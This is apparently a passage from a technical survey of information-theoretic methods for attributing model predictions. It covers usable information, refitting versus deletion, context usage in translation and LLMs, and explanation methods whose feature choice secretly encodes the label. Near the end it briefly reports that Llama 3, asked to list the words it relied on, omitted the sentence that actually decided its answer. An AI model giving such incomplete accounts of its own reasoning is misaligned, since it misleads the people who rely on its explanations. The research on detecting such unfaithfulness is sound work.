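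The method has no term for redundancy because independent inputs do not share information, but combinations of independent inputs can still overlap in the information they provide about the output. For example, suppose a model has three independent binary inputs, and its output shows whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal. No input is informative alone, so all 2 bits of information about the output are synergy. Any two inputs still provide 1 bit, so removing any one input loses 1 bit of synergy, and the three losses add up to 3 bits. Bohm and colleagues state that such losses must add up to at least twice the synergy, which would be 4 bits here, so their bound does not hold in general.

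Making all inputs equally common also changes what is measured. For the emergency flag that is on in 1% of reports, the method gives the channel capacity of 1 bit instead of the 0.081 bits in the observed reports. The method is poorly suited to questions about the true label, because an input helps predict real accidents only through the combinations that occur.

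## What a predictor could use and what a given model does use

Usable information describes the best predictor in a family, but attribution usually concerns one trained model, which may ignore part of its input or use it badly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* compares two systems that have equal usable information but use it differently. Each system sees an example that reveals a hidden bit θ, stores θ, and must then answer x XOR θ for a new bit x. One system combines x with the stored θ and is always right. The other ignores θ and answers x, so it is wrong whenever θ is 1, which is half of the time. For any given x, a predictor could compute the right answer from the stored θ in either system, so θ provides 1 bit of usable information in both.

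The difference appears when we calculate what each system gains. For a particular model f,

gain of f = H_V(Y|∅) − average loss of f = I_V(X→Y) − [average loss of f − H_V(Y|X)]

The term in brackets is how far the model falls short of the best predictor in its family, and it is never negative. If both systems give their answers a probability of 0.9, the one that uses the stored bit has a loss of 0.152 bits and a gain of 0.848 bits. The other has an average loss of 1.737 bits and a gain of −0.737 bits, so its loss would be lower if it gave each answer a probability of 0.5.

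Shrinking the family to one trained model and all constant predictions does not solve the problem. Usable information would then equal the model's gain when that gain is positive. If the input made the model's predictions worse, usable information would be zero, because the best choice in the family would be a constant.

### Refitting and removal

To measure what one part of an input contributes, an analyst can either train a new model without that part or delete it and rerun the existing model. Both methods can fail in the following example. A form has two fields, A and C, which always match and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label equals A. A trained model uses only A and gives the true label a probability of 0.9, so it gains 0.848 bits over a 50/50 guess, all from A.

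- *Refitting.* A new model trained without A learns to read C instead. Its loss is also 0.152 bits, so A seems to contribute nothing.
- *Removal.* If the existing model treats a blank field as 0, it gives the label 0 a probability of 0.9 on every form. As when the parity predictor received an empty input it had not been trained on, A then seems to contribute 1.585 bits, more than the label's entropy of 1 bit.

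Refitting shows whether a model of this kind needs A, which is useful when deciding what data to collect. But the result describes the new model, and the original never used C. Removing A does test the original model, but on an input unlike any in its training data. Part of the 1.585 bits comes from the model's response to a blank field, not from the information in A.

Refitting also requires training a new model for every part or group of parts, and small differences between training runs can hide small contributions. Removal only requires running the same model again, so it is the usual choice for explaining single predictions.

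A third option is to leave out parts of the input at random during training, so that training includes blanks. In the example, such a model could learn to use C whenever A is blank. Deleting A would then not worsen its predictions. That result would correctly describe this model, but not a classifier that someone else had trained on complete forms.

### Usable information for a single case

Pointwise usable information gives a value for one input x and its label y. Ethayarajh and colleagues define it as

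PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

where g is the best predictor in the family without the input and g′ is the best one with it. The average over all cases is the usable information.

For logistic regression in the parity example, g gives each parity a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit. With the input, the loss is 0.329 bits for the numbers 0 and 3, which therefore score 1 − 0.329 = 0.671 bits. The loss is 1.364 bits for 1 and 2, which score 1 − 1.364 = −0.364 bits. The average score is 0.153 bits, as before.

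A negative value means that the best predictor gives the true label a lower probability with the input than without it. This can happen because the label is wrong, the case is unusual or, as with the numbers 1 and 2, the family cannot fit every case at once. The prediction may still be correct. If three quarters of accidents are falls and a classifier gives the code "fall" a probability of 0.6 for a particular fall, the score is log₂(0.6/0.75) = −0.322 bits, although "fall" is still the most likely code.

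The score depends on the other cases in the dataset as well as on the input and label. In an example from Ethayarajh and colleagues, the review "That was great!" would have a different score in a set of restaurant reviews than in a set of film reviews. For the same reason, the average score of a subset is not the subset's usable information. A subset with only one label has zero usable information because there is nothing to predict, but its average score can be high.

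The score may also depend on which of several equally good predictors the analyst finds. In the parity example with one cut-off, separating 0 from the other numbers lowers the average loss by 0.311 bits, and so does separating 3 from the others. The number 0 scores 1 bit with the first cut-off and 0.415 bits with the second. Many different neural networks can reach nearly the same average loss, so whether pointwise scores are stable has to be tested empirically.

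### Two fine-tuned models

Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate the scores by fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained language model on the inputs and another on empty strings. For each held-out case, they subtract the first copy's log loss from the second's. Their experiments used four small language models, including BERT, that newer models have long since surpassed.

Each example in the main dataset, SNLI, pairs a sentence called the premise with one called the hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Scores for the same pair were similar across different models, with correlations above 0.80, and across four training runs of BERT, with correlations above 0.85. The scores were less consistent on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where correlations between models ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. CoLA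 has less usable information for these models, so noise accounts for more of each score.

Low scores helped identify doubtful labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged several of the ten lowest-scoring CoLA sentences to be mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed.", which scored −3.510 bits and is listed in the dataset as ungrammatical. On all three datasets they examined, predictions began to go wrong at a score of around 0.5 bits, even though the datasets did not all have the same number of labels.

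To find out what the models used, they altered the SNLI inputs and measured usable information again. The table gives BERT's average pointwise score in bits for each label:

| Label | Both sentences | Both, with the words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only | Only the words they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 | 0.415 |
| Neither | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 | 0.177 |
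| Contradicted | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 | 0.298 |

Shuffling the words preserved 92% to 95% of the information, even though word order can decide whether one sentence implies another. The hypothesis alone provided about half of it, which should not be possible if the label depends on how the two sentences relate. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their wording, a flaw that earlier studies had also found.

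Another experiment used social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text had 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT. Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted everything except 50 hand-picked, potentially offensive words, mostly slurs. The remaining words had 0.490 bits, or 68% of the total. Nearly all of this, 0.482 bits, was information beyond what the post's sentiment provided.

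This shows that a classifier could do well on the dataset by looking for a short list of words, but a classifier trained on full posts may instead rely on other clues in the posts that contain slurs.

Fine-tuning a new model for every word would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues measured each word's contribution with the existing model. They deleted the word from every sentence of a given class that contained it and averaged the rise in log loss. In CoLA's ungrammatical sentences, deleting "book" raised the loss most, by an average of 2.737 bits, followed by "is" at 2.659. In the grammatical sentences, deleting a word never raised it by more than 0.30 bits on average.

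The high values probably reflect the effects of deletion more than how informative the words were. Deleting "book" raised the loss by 2.737 bits. If the deletion had only returned the model to the overall label frequencies, a rise that large would require that at most 15% of all sentences be ungrammatical. More likely, the model often became confident that the shortened sentence was grammatical. It may even have been right, since deleting a word can correct a sentence, but the method still scores the prediction against the original label.

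### Shuffling and deleting long context

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied refitting to language models. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model predicted text that followed 512 earlier tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every way of altering those earlier tokens, they trained new models on the altered text and calculated

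share lost = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss without the context − loss with full context)

The results depend on how far the predicted text was from the altered part:

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Lost for the next 256 tokens | Lost for the 256 after those |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
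| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |

The exact order of words mattered less than which words occurred close together. The last row tests whether distant text helps only by revealing the topic. Replacing that text with older text from the same article, which usually has the same topic, lost more than half of the information.

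Deleting words often removed little information. Over the next 256 tokens, keeping only nouns lost 20% of the information, and keeping nouns and verbs lost 13%. Over the following 256, models given only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted better than those given the full text. The paper's abstract gives a loss of less than 15% both for keeping only nouns and for shuffling the words within sentences. That figure is too low for some of the results, since shuffling words within sentences lost 55% over the later 256 tokens.

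In theory, deleting words cannot help, because the best predictor given the full text could ignore those words. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text gave their models less opportunity to overfit. Refitting therefore measures the combined effect of the lost words and of changes in training. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only roughly 4%, or about 0.06 bits per token, so losing 20% of that gain is a loss of only about 0.01 bits per token.

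They also tried removal, which alters the context of a single model trained on intact text. During training, they had replaced parts of its context with padding so that missing text would be familiar. Over the next 256 tokens, small changes in word order again had little effect. Deleting classes of words hurt the fixed model badly, although refitted models had lost little from the same deletions. The refitted models show that words such as "the" and "of" in distant text carry very little information, and that the fixed model predicted poorly because it could not handle text that lacked them. An analyst using only removal would have concluded that these words carry a lot.

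### Cross-mutual information

Another approach compares the log losses of trained models and does not assume that either is the best in its family. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, define the cross-mutual information from a source sentence S to its translation T as

XMI(S→T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T|S)

H_LM is the average log loss of a language model that predicts the translation without seeing the source, and H_MT is the average log loss of a translation model that sees it. If both models gave the true probabilities, the difference H_LM − H_MT would be the mutual information between source and translation, which is the same in both translation directions.

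They trained 40 translation systems between English and 20 other European languages on proceedings of the European Parliament, using the same 190,733 sentences in every language. The averages, in bits per sentence, were:

| Direction | Loss without the source | Loss with the source | Cross-mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Out of English | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 |

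BLEU, a standard score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, had suggested the opposite, averaging 43.5 into English and 38.7 out of it. But BLEU scores for different target languages are not comparable, partly because some languages express in one word what others express in several. For Finnish, BLEU was 38.2 into English and 30.5 out of it, while cross-mutual information was 92.1 bits into English and 98.0 bits out of it.

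The claim in the paper's title needs more caution than the table may suggest. For any pair of models,

XMI(S→T) = I(S;T) + (excess loss of the language model) − (excess loss of the translation model)

where the excess is the loss above the true entropy. Since I(S;T) is the same in both directions, the whole difference of 5.2 bits comes from the models' shortcomings. Translation out of English may have been easier to learn, but the language models for the other languages may also have been worse. A poor language model raises cross-mutual information just as a good translation model does. The losses with the source are almost equal, so nearly all of the gap comes from the losses without it.

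### One model with and without context

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, reduce this problem by using a single model for both losses. They ask how much the surrounding sentences C help to translate a sentence X into Y, and define conditional cross-mutual information as

CXMI(C→Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X, C)

where both terms are average log losses of the same model. During training, the number of previous sentences it receives varies at random, up to four. The model therefore learns to work with different amounts of context, and a difference in loss cannot come from a different architecture or training run.

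The measure describes what this model does with context, and it is negative if the context makes predictions worse. In translation from English into German, the immediately preceding sentence helped most. Earlier sentences added little, and including more English ones sometimes reduced the benefit. Previous German sentences helped more than previous English ones, and a model pretrained on 82 million sentence pairs made almost no use of the English ones.

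Fernandes and colleagues checked the measure against tests in which the right word depends on context. For example, the English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. They marked the cases that the model got right with context but wrong without it, and correlated these marks with the measure for each sentence. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These correlations are modest, as we should expect, because each test covers only one of the many uses of context that the measure includes.

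Overall translation scores can miss such effects. Giving the pretrained model the previous German sentence raised its accuracy on German pronouns from 47% to 77%, but raised BLEU only from 35.10 to 35.22. Most words do not depend on earlier sentences, so improvements on the few that do barely change a score averaged over all words.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) therefore defines a pointwise version. For word number i of the translation, it is

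log [ q(yᵢ | earlier words, x, C) / q(yᵢ | earlier words, x) ]

where q is the model's probability. The values for the words add up to the value for the sentence, because the probability of a sentence is the product of these word probabilities. The paper applied the measure to talks translated from English into 14 languages and examined the words with the highest values. Besides pronouns and consistent word choice, these included forms of address, such as "tu" and "vous" in French, and verb forms. Spanish, for instance, has several past-tense forms where English has one, so the translator may need earlier sentences to choose between them.

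Training with and without context works for context as a whole, but it is limited for attribution because the analyst must control the training and include in it each kind of omission they want to test. A model trained to predict without previous sentences may still predict poorly when a single word is deleted.

### Information in a model's layers

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar measure inside large language models. The researchers gave models a passage containing an answer and measured how much information about that answer each layer held. They used the model's own output step, which normally acts only on the last layer, to convert each layer's values into word probabilities, then calculated the log loss of the right answer.

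The information rose through a series of layers and then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models, it was generally higher in some intermediate layers than in the last one. In one example, the passage gave the answer "Google", which was the most likely word at layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

Yuan and colleagues call their measure usable information, but they calculate it with one fixed way of reading each layer instead of searching for the best predictor. A low value in an early layer may only mean that the output step cannot read the information in that form, and a trained probe might find it. At the last layer, the calculation gives the model's actual loss, so the fall in the value before that layer is a sign that the model failed to use something it had already computed.

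An experiment that changed the model supports this interpretation. Yuan and colleagues multiplied the values in one layer by five, choosing the layer that gave the best accuracy on separate validation questions. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a dataset of short factual questions from 54.3% to 75.0%. Taking the answer from the best intermediate layer gave 70.8%, so most of the additional correct answers were already readable there. The multiplication helped mainly on questions where the passage disagreed with what the model had learned in training. On the others, accuracy rose only from 90.9% to 91.3%.

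### When the answer is already in the weights

A passage may support an answer that the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 without a passage and 0.95 with it. The passage contributes log₂(0.95/0.25) = 1.93 bits. After training on the same facts, the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 without the passage and still 0.95 with it, so the same passage now contributes only 0.08 bits. The weights now store the passage's content, so the model can still use it when the passage is deleted.

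*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested how fine-tuning changes the results of four attribution methods on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The test set contained 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages, three from documents used in the fine-tuning and three from documents that were not. Each method ranked the passages for the model before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives the most weight to the highest ranks and equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

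The paper treats this instability as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer should count as support regardless of what the model's weights contain. That is right if the user wants to check the answer against evidence, since a system that discards low-scoring passages could discard the text that confirms the answer. But if the score is meant to measure how much the passage changed this model's output, a lower score after fine-tuning is correct, because the passage changed the output less.

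A low score is still ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or its content may already be in the weights. The paper used each method's scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, and the best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that the four methods' scores are poor evidence about the source of an answer. None of them was designed for this task, so another method might still identify the source.

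Passages can also duplicate one another. For the largest model before fine-tuning, the top three passages chosen by the TracLLM method alone raised accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, because the other three could partly replace them. Testing only removal would therefore have underestimated the top three.

### Irrelevant context

Text that reveals nothing about an answer has zero usable information, since the best predictor can ignore it. A given model may not ignore it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, placed different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin", the score that the model converts into a probability:

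| Sentence placed before the question | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did. If the other logits stayed the same, a change of −2.3 would divide the odds of "Berlin" by about 10. The sentence about Paris raised the logit of "Berlin" although it does not mention Germany, probably because it shows what kind of answer to give.

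Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They found a small group that attended to the irrelevant sentence while contributing less to the right answer. "Berlin" lost support mainly because these heads passed on less information from the question itself. The heads also promoted words related to the irrelevant sentence, but this had a smaller effect. A method that measures only what the sentence adds would miss most of the loss.

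They tested the explanation by intervening on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they blocked about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context, the models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost to irrelevant text, averaged over four tasks. The tasks included school mathematics problems and questions about medical abstracts. Replacing the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy, but this requires knowing in advance which text is irrelevant.

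The choice of heads matters. Restoring the outputs of all the heads in the middle layers to their values without context recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer. Blocking the selected heads kept most of that benefit.

### Texts that become more informative to machines

Usable information can also change when people write differently. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* examines whether product listings on Etsy have become more informative to AI systems. It uses the term "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that influences AI agents' decisions without making things noticeably worse for people. The data cover about 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 5 million from after.

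GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over each listing in a sample. For each period, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to predict these decisions, one with the text and one without it. The average pointwise score was 0.645 bits before the release and rose by 0.143 bits afterwards. Because the researchers had balanced the two decisions, the maximum was 1 bit, so the rise was 40% of the largest possible increase.

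A survey found no clear change for human readers. Respondents estimated how well another person could predict their own choices from a listing. The result was 0.015 bits lower for the newer listings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014. The survey is weaker evidence than the result for machines because it relies on people's guesses about how predictable they are.

Two comparisons make simple explanations of the increase less likely. When GPT-5-mini rewrote old listings without changing the facts, the score rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished wording alone does not explain it. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no detectable change over the same period.

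The label in this study is GPT-5-mini's decision, so the measure concerns a model's output, not the quality of the product. A higher value means the text makes the decision easier to predict, even when that decision is a rejection. Deleting single words showed that both "scarce" and "junk" made decisions more predictable. The value also depends on what a fine-tuned Llama can extract, although repeating the analysis with other models gave similar increases. The data are observational, so they cannot show that sellers changed their listings because of ChatGPT or intended to influence AI agents.

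## Explanation methods built on mutual information

Some explanation methods search for the parts of an input that have the most mutual information with the model's prediction and present those as the explanation, rather than scoring parts that an analyst has chosen. Such a search exploits any flaw in how it measures the information, and the best-known early method measured it in a seriously flawed way.

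### Learning to Explain

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a neural network called a selector, which reads an input x and picks a set S of k features. It can pick different features for different inputs. Its objective is to maximise

I(X_S;Ŷ)

where X_S stands for the selected features and Ŷ is an output sampled from the model's probabilities. The true label does not appear, so the method answers a question about the model's output. But it measures what the selected features reveal about the output, not whether changing them would change it. In the copied-input example, where the model outputs field A and ignores its copy C, selecting C scores 1 bit, the same as selecting A.

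For each input, the best selector picks the features with the lowest expected log loss, which is the average of −log₂ p(ŷ|x_S) over the outputs the model might give. The model cannot supply p(ŷ|x_S), because it only gives probabilities for complete inputs. A second network, q, therefore has to estimate them. Using q instead of p raises the average log loss by the divergence between them, so

I(X_S;Ŷ) ≥ H(Ŷ) + average of log₂ q(ŷ|x_S)

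Training maximises the right side, which is called a variational lower bound. A single network q handles every possible set S because its input always has full length, with zeros in place of the unselected features. The selector and q train together. After training, explaining an input takes one pass through the selector, while two older methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, run the model thousands of times.

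### When the choice of features gives away the answer

The zeros also reveal to q the selector's choice of features, which can depend on the whole input. If q uses this, the right side of the inequality becomes a lower bound on the information in the values and the choice together, which can be far more than the information in the values alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features.

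Suppose an accident form has three fields. The cause, which is a fall half of the time, determines the classifier's output. The inspector's initials and the paper size have no connection with it. The selector may show q one field:

- *An honest selector* always shows the cause. The second network predicts the output perfectly, and the score is 1 bit.
- *An encoding selector* shows the initials if the accident was a fall and the paper size if it was not. The second network ignores what the field contains and checks which field is filled in. It also predicts perfectly, so the score is again 1 bit, although neither field has any information about the output.

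The objective gives the two selectors the same score. Some methods, such as INVASE, also subtract a penalty for each feature shown, to keep explanations short, and this penalty favours the encoding selector. That selector could show the initials for falls and nothing for other accidents. This would still reveal exactly which accidents were falls, but it would show only half a field on average, while the honest selector always shows one.

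Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under such a penalty never shows more than one feature. They also prove that this selector leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. In their example of a patient with chest pain, the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can show the scan or the X-ray and omit the troponin level, because its choice already conveys whether the level was abnormal.

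Their remedy is to train the predictor separately, on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each feature. The tosses are independent of the input, so the pattern of hidden features reveals nothing about the label, and the predictor must learn p(y|x_S) from the values of the visible features. Given only the inspector's initials, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a fall, and the encoding selector gains 0 bits. Jethani and colleagues call this predictor EVAL-X when they use it to test explanations, and they call their method for training a selector with such a predictor REAL-X.

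They compared the methods on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The choice of one pixel can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, which is more than enough to identify one of ten digits, since that takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

| Method | Correct answers, own predictor | Correct answers, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Explain, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
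| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A model with access to every pixel was 97.8% accurate. The single pixel appeared to allow almost the same accuracy, although its value predicted the label barely better than guessing. In another test, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected parts of 50 chest X-rays were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and Learning to Explain had 3.57. Both experiments used true labels, so they concern information about the label, not about an existing model's output.

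### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem exactly. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects the set of features v, and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, with positive probability, it shows values x_v for which

Y and E_v are dependent given x_v

The method's choice of these features gives information about the label that their values do not. On the accident form, the probability of a fall stays at 0.5 if we know only the initials, but rises to 1 if we also know that the selector picked them.

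The definition also covers less obvious cases. In an example by Puli and colleagues, A, B and C are independent fair bits. If C is 1, the label equals A with a probability of 0.9, and if C is 0, it equals B with a probability of 0.9. An explanation shows A when C is 1 and B when C is 0, but never shows C. The value of A alone matches the label with a probability of 0.7. Knowing that the explanation selected A raises this to 0.9, so the explanation encodes. EVAL-X gives the following gains over a prediction without any input:

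| What the explanation shows | Does it encode? | Gain under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| C and the bit that C makes relevant | No | 0.531 bits |
| A or B, depending on C | Yes | 0.363 bits |
| Always A | No | 0.119 bits |
| Always C | No | 0 bits |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But people usually want short explanations, and a limit on length can exclude the best one. If only one bit is allowed in this example, the encoding explanation scores highest. REAL-X has the same weakness, because it trains its selector to score well on this kind of measure. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a simulation, it produced this type of encoding for at least 80% of the inputs. When they limited it to one patch per image in a task with photographs of cats and dogs, it did so for the whole dataset.

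Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for what the choice reveals:

STRIPE-X = average of log₂ p(y|x_v) − α × average of I(E_v;Y|x_v)

For the explanation that shows A or B, the first term is −0.637 bits and the choice adds 0.147 bits of information. With α = 20, the weight Puli and colleagues used in their experiments, the score is −3.57 bits. An explanation that does not encode cannot score below −H(Y), which is −1 bit here, so a lower score is evidence of encoding if the estimates are accurate. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α ranks any encoding explanation below any non-encoding one, but how large depends on the two explanations, so a fixed α could miss very weak encoding.

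They also tested Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on film reviews with two adjectives, one about the writer's day and one about the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told the model to list every word it had based its choice on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which of the two adjectives did so. A reader of these lists would wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered.

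The definition and the score both apply to true labels, where they concern information about the label, and to labels sampled from a model, where they concern information about the model's output.

### Counting the bits that must pass

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add noise inside a trained image classifier and measure how much information has to get through for it to keep recognising a given class. Let R be the value of an internal feature at one place in the image. They replace it with

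Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. The feature passes unchanged if λ = 1, and noise replaces it completely if λ = 0. For each image, the method looks for the values of λ that minimise

log loss for the class + β × information passed

The classifier's weights stay fixed, and β sets the penalty on information. Summing the bits at each location produces a heat map. In one photograph, the monkeys' faces had up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree had almost none.

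The exact amount of information passed is I(R;Z), the average divergence of p(z|r) from p(z). Calculating p(z) would require averaging over everything the internal features could be, so Schulz and colleagues use a normal distribution q(z) instead, with the mean and variance of R. This gives

average of D(p(z|r)‖q(z)) = I(R;Z) + D(p(z)‖q(z))

A divergence is never negative, so the count on the left is an upper bound on the mutual information. For a single normally distributed feature and λ = ½, the count is 0.639 bits and the mutual information is 0.5 bits. The distribution q also treats all features as independent. If two such features are exact copies and receive separate noise, the count is 1.279 bits, but the mutual information is only 0.792 bits.

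These bits measure how much of R gets through, not how much it reveals about the class. With 1,000 possible classes, an input can carry at most 9.97 bits of information about the class, but four pixels with 3 bits each add up to 12. A high count means that the classifier needs a precise version of a region. The method therefore shows only how much of each region the model needs to keep predicting this class. If the class is the true label, this is what the model needs to stay accurate.

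A count of zero is easier to interpret. Because the count is an upper bound, zero means that no information from the region passed, so the region is not necessary for the prediction. This holds only if the classifier still predicts the class after the noise is added. When β is very high, the method discards everything and the map is zero everywhere, but the probability of the class also falls to 0, so the zeros do not show that any region is unnecessary.

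A region that is not necessary may still affect the output. Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" if either of two identical features is high. Noise can replace one of them without changing the prediction, so that feature may score zero, even though the classifier uses both when there is no noise. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The method can also remove evidence against the class, because this lowers the log loss. A region containing such evidence scores close to zero even if removing it greatly changes the class's probability.

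The map has the resolution of an internal layer, so the method stretches it to the size of the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, note that this works only if the internal features keep the layout of the image, as they do in convolutional networks. Measuring in an earlier layer would give a sharper map, but the normal approximation is worse there and the count overestimates the true value by more. In their test on a photograph of a broom, the broom disappeared from the map when they moved the measurement towards the first layer.

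Their method moves the measurement to the input in three steps:

1. Find the noise levels in a deep layer, as before.
2. Find a mask that adds noise to the input itself and produces the same distribution of deep features as in step 1.
3. Start from this noisy input and optimise a second mask, which keeps only what the prediction needs.

The method gives one score per pixel or word and does not require a convolutional network. It can be used to answer the same question about the model as the older method, but its bits have a different meaning. Under the formula by Zhang and colleagues, a pixel that passes step 2 unchanged is assigned 0 bits in step 3, however much of it the final mask lets through. A value of 0 bits therefore does not show that a pixel was unnecessary, so the scores they report are the values of the final mask, from 0 to 1.

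In *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Davis, Bhatt and colleagues use the name "neural information flow" for a different calculation. They estimate the mutual information between connected neurons, multiply the values along each path from an input to an output, and add up the products. A product can exceed the amount of information the path can carry. For example, if two links in a row each copy a 2-bit number, the product is 4, but only 2 bits arrive. The score ranks inputs by their association with the output and involves no intervention, so it is not causal information flow.

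### Masks that reveal the class

Researchers often compare explanation methods by deleting the pixels that each method ranks highest, training a new classifier on the damaged images and measuring its accuracy. In this test, called ROAR, a large fall in accuracy counts as a sign that the method found the important pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class.

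Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation method marks the object, and the test deletes it and trains a new classifier on the altered images. The new classifier can still answer perfectly from the position of the hole, so accuracy does not fall and the good method gets the worst possible score.

Let x′ be the damaged image, M the mask that shows which pixels are missing, and C the class. Rong and colleagues split the information that remains into three terms:

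I(x′;C) = I(x′;C|M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C|x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the damaged image. If the test fills the gaps with a single colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second. In the left-right example, the terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits.

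To measure the leak on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier only on masks, without pixel values. The masks came from eight attribution methods applied to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With masks from one method, the classifier was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on full images.

They then made the masks harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12, and solving the equations for all missing pixels together fills larger gaps. The table gives rank correlations between the results of different versions of the test:

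| Versions compared | Single colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When deleted pixels were filled with a single colour, the ranking of explanation methods depended on the order of deletion. One method ranked last of four when the most important pixels were deleted first, but best when the least important were deleted first. With the new filling, the rankings from the two orders mostly agreed, and retraining the model made little difference. Skipping the retraining cut the time to evaluate one explanation method from 78 minutes to 33 seconds.

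Retraining measures how much information about the true label remains in the damaged images, while testing the original classifier measures that model's accuracy. Agreement between the two does not show that either ranking is correct. Puli and colleagues show that the removal test can also give encoding explanations high scores. In the example with bits A, B and C, the explanation that hides C scores best because deleting the relevant bit leaves nothing that predicts the label.

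### Dependent features in recent methods

In 2025, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi dealt with dependent features by reporting redundancy and synergy separately. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, keep a single score. For each feature Xᵢ, they choose a small group N of other features that depend strongly on it, and calculate

U = I(Xᵢ;Ŷ|X_N)

J = I(Xᵢ, X_N;Ŷ)

score = 2U / (U + J)

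U is the information about the model's output that the feature adds to its neighbours, and J is the information that the feature and its neighbours carry together. The score is 0 if the neighbours make the feature redundant, and 1 if the neighbours carry no information about the output and the feature adds some.

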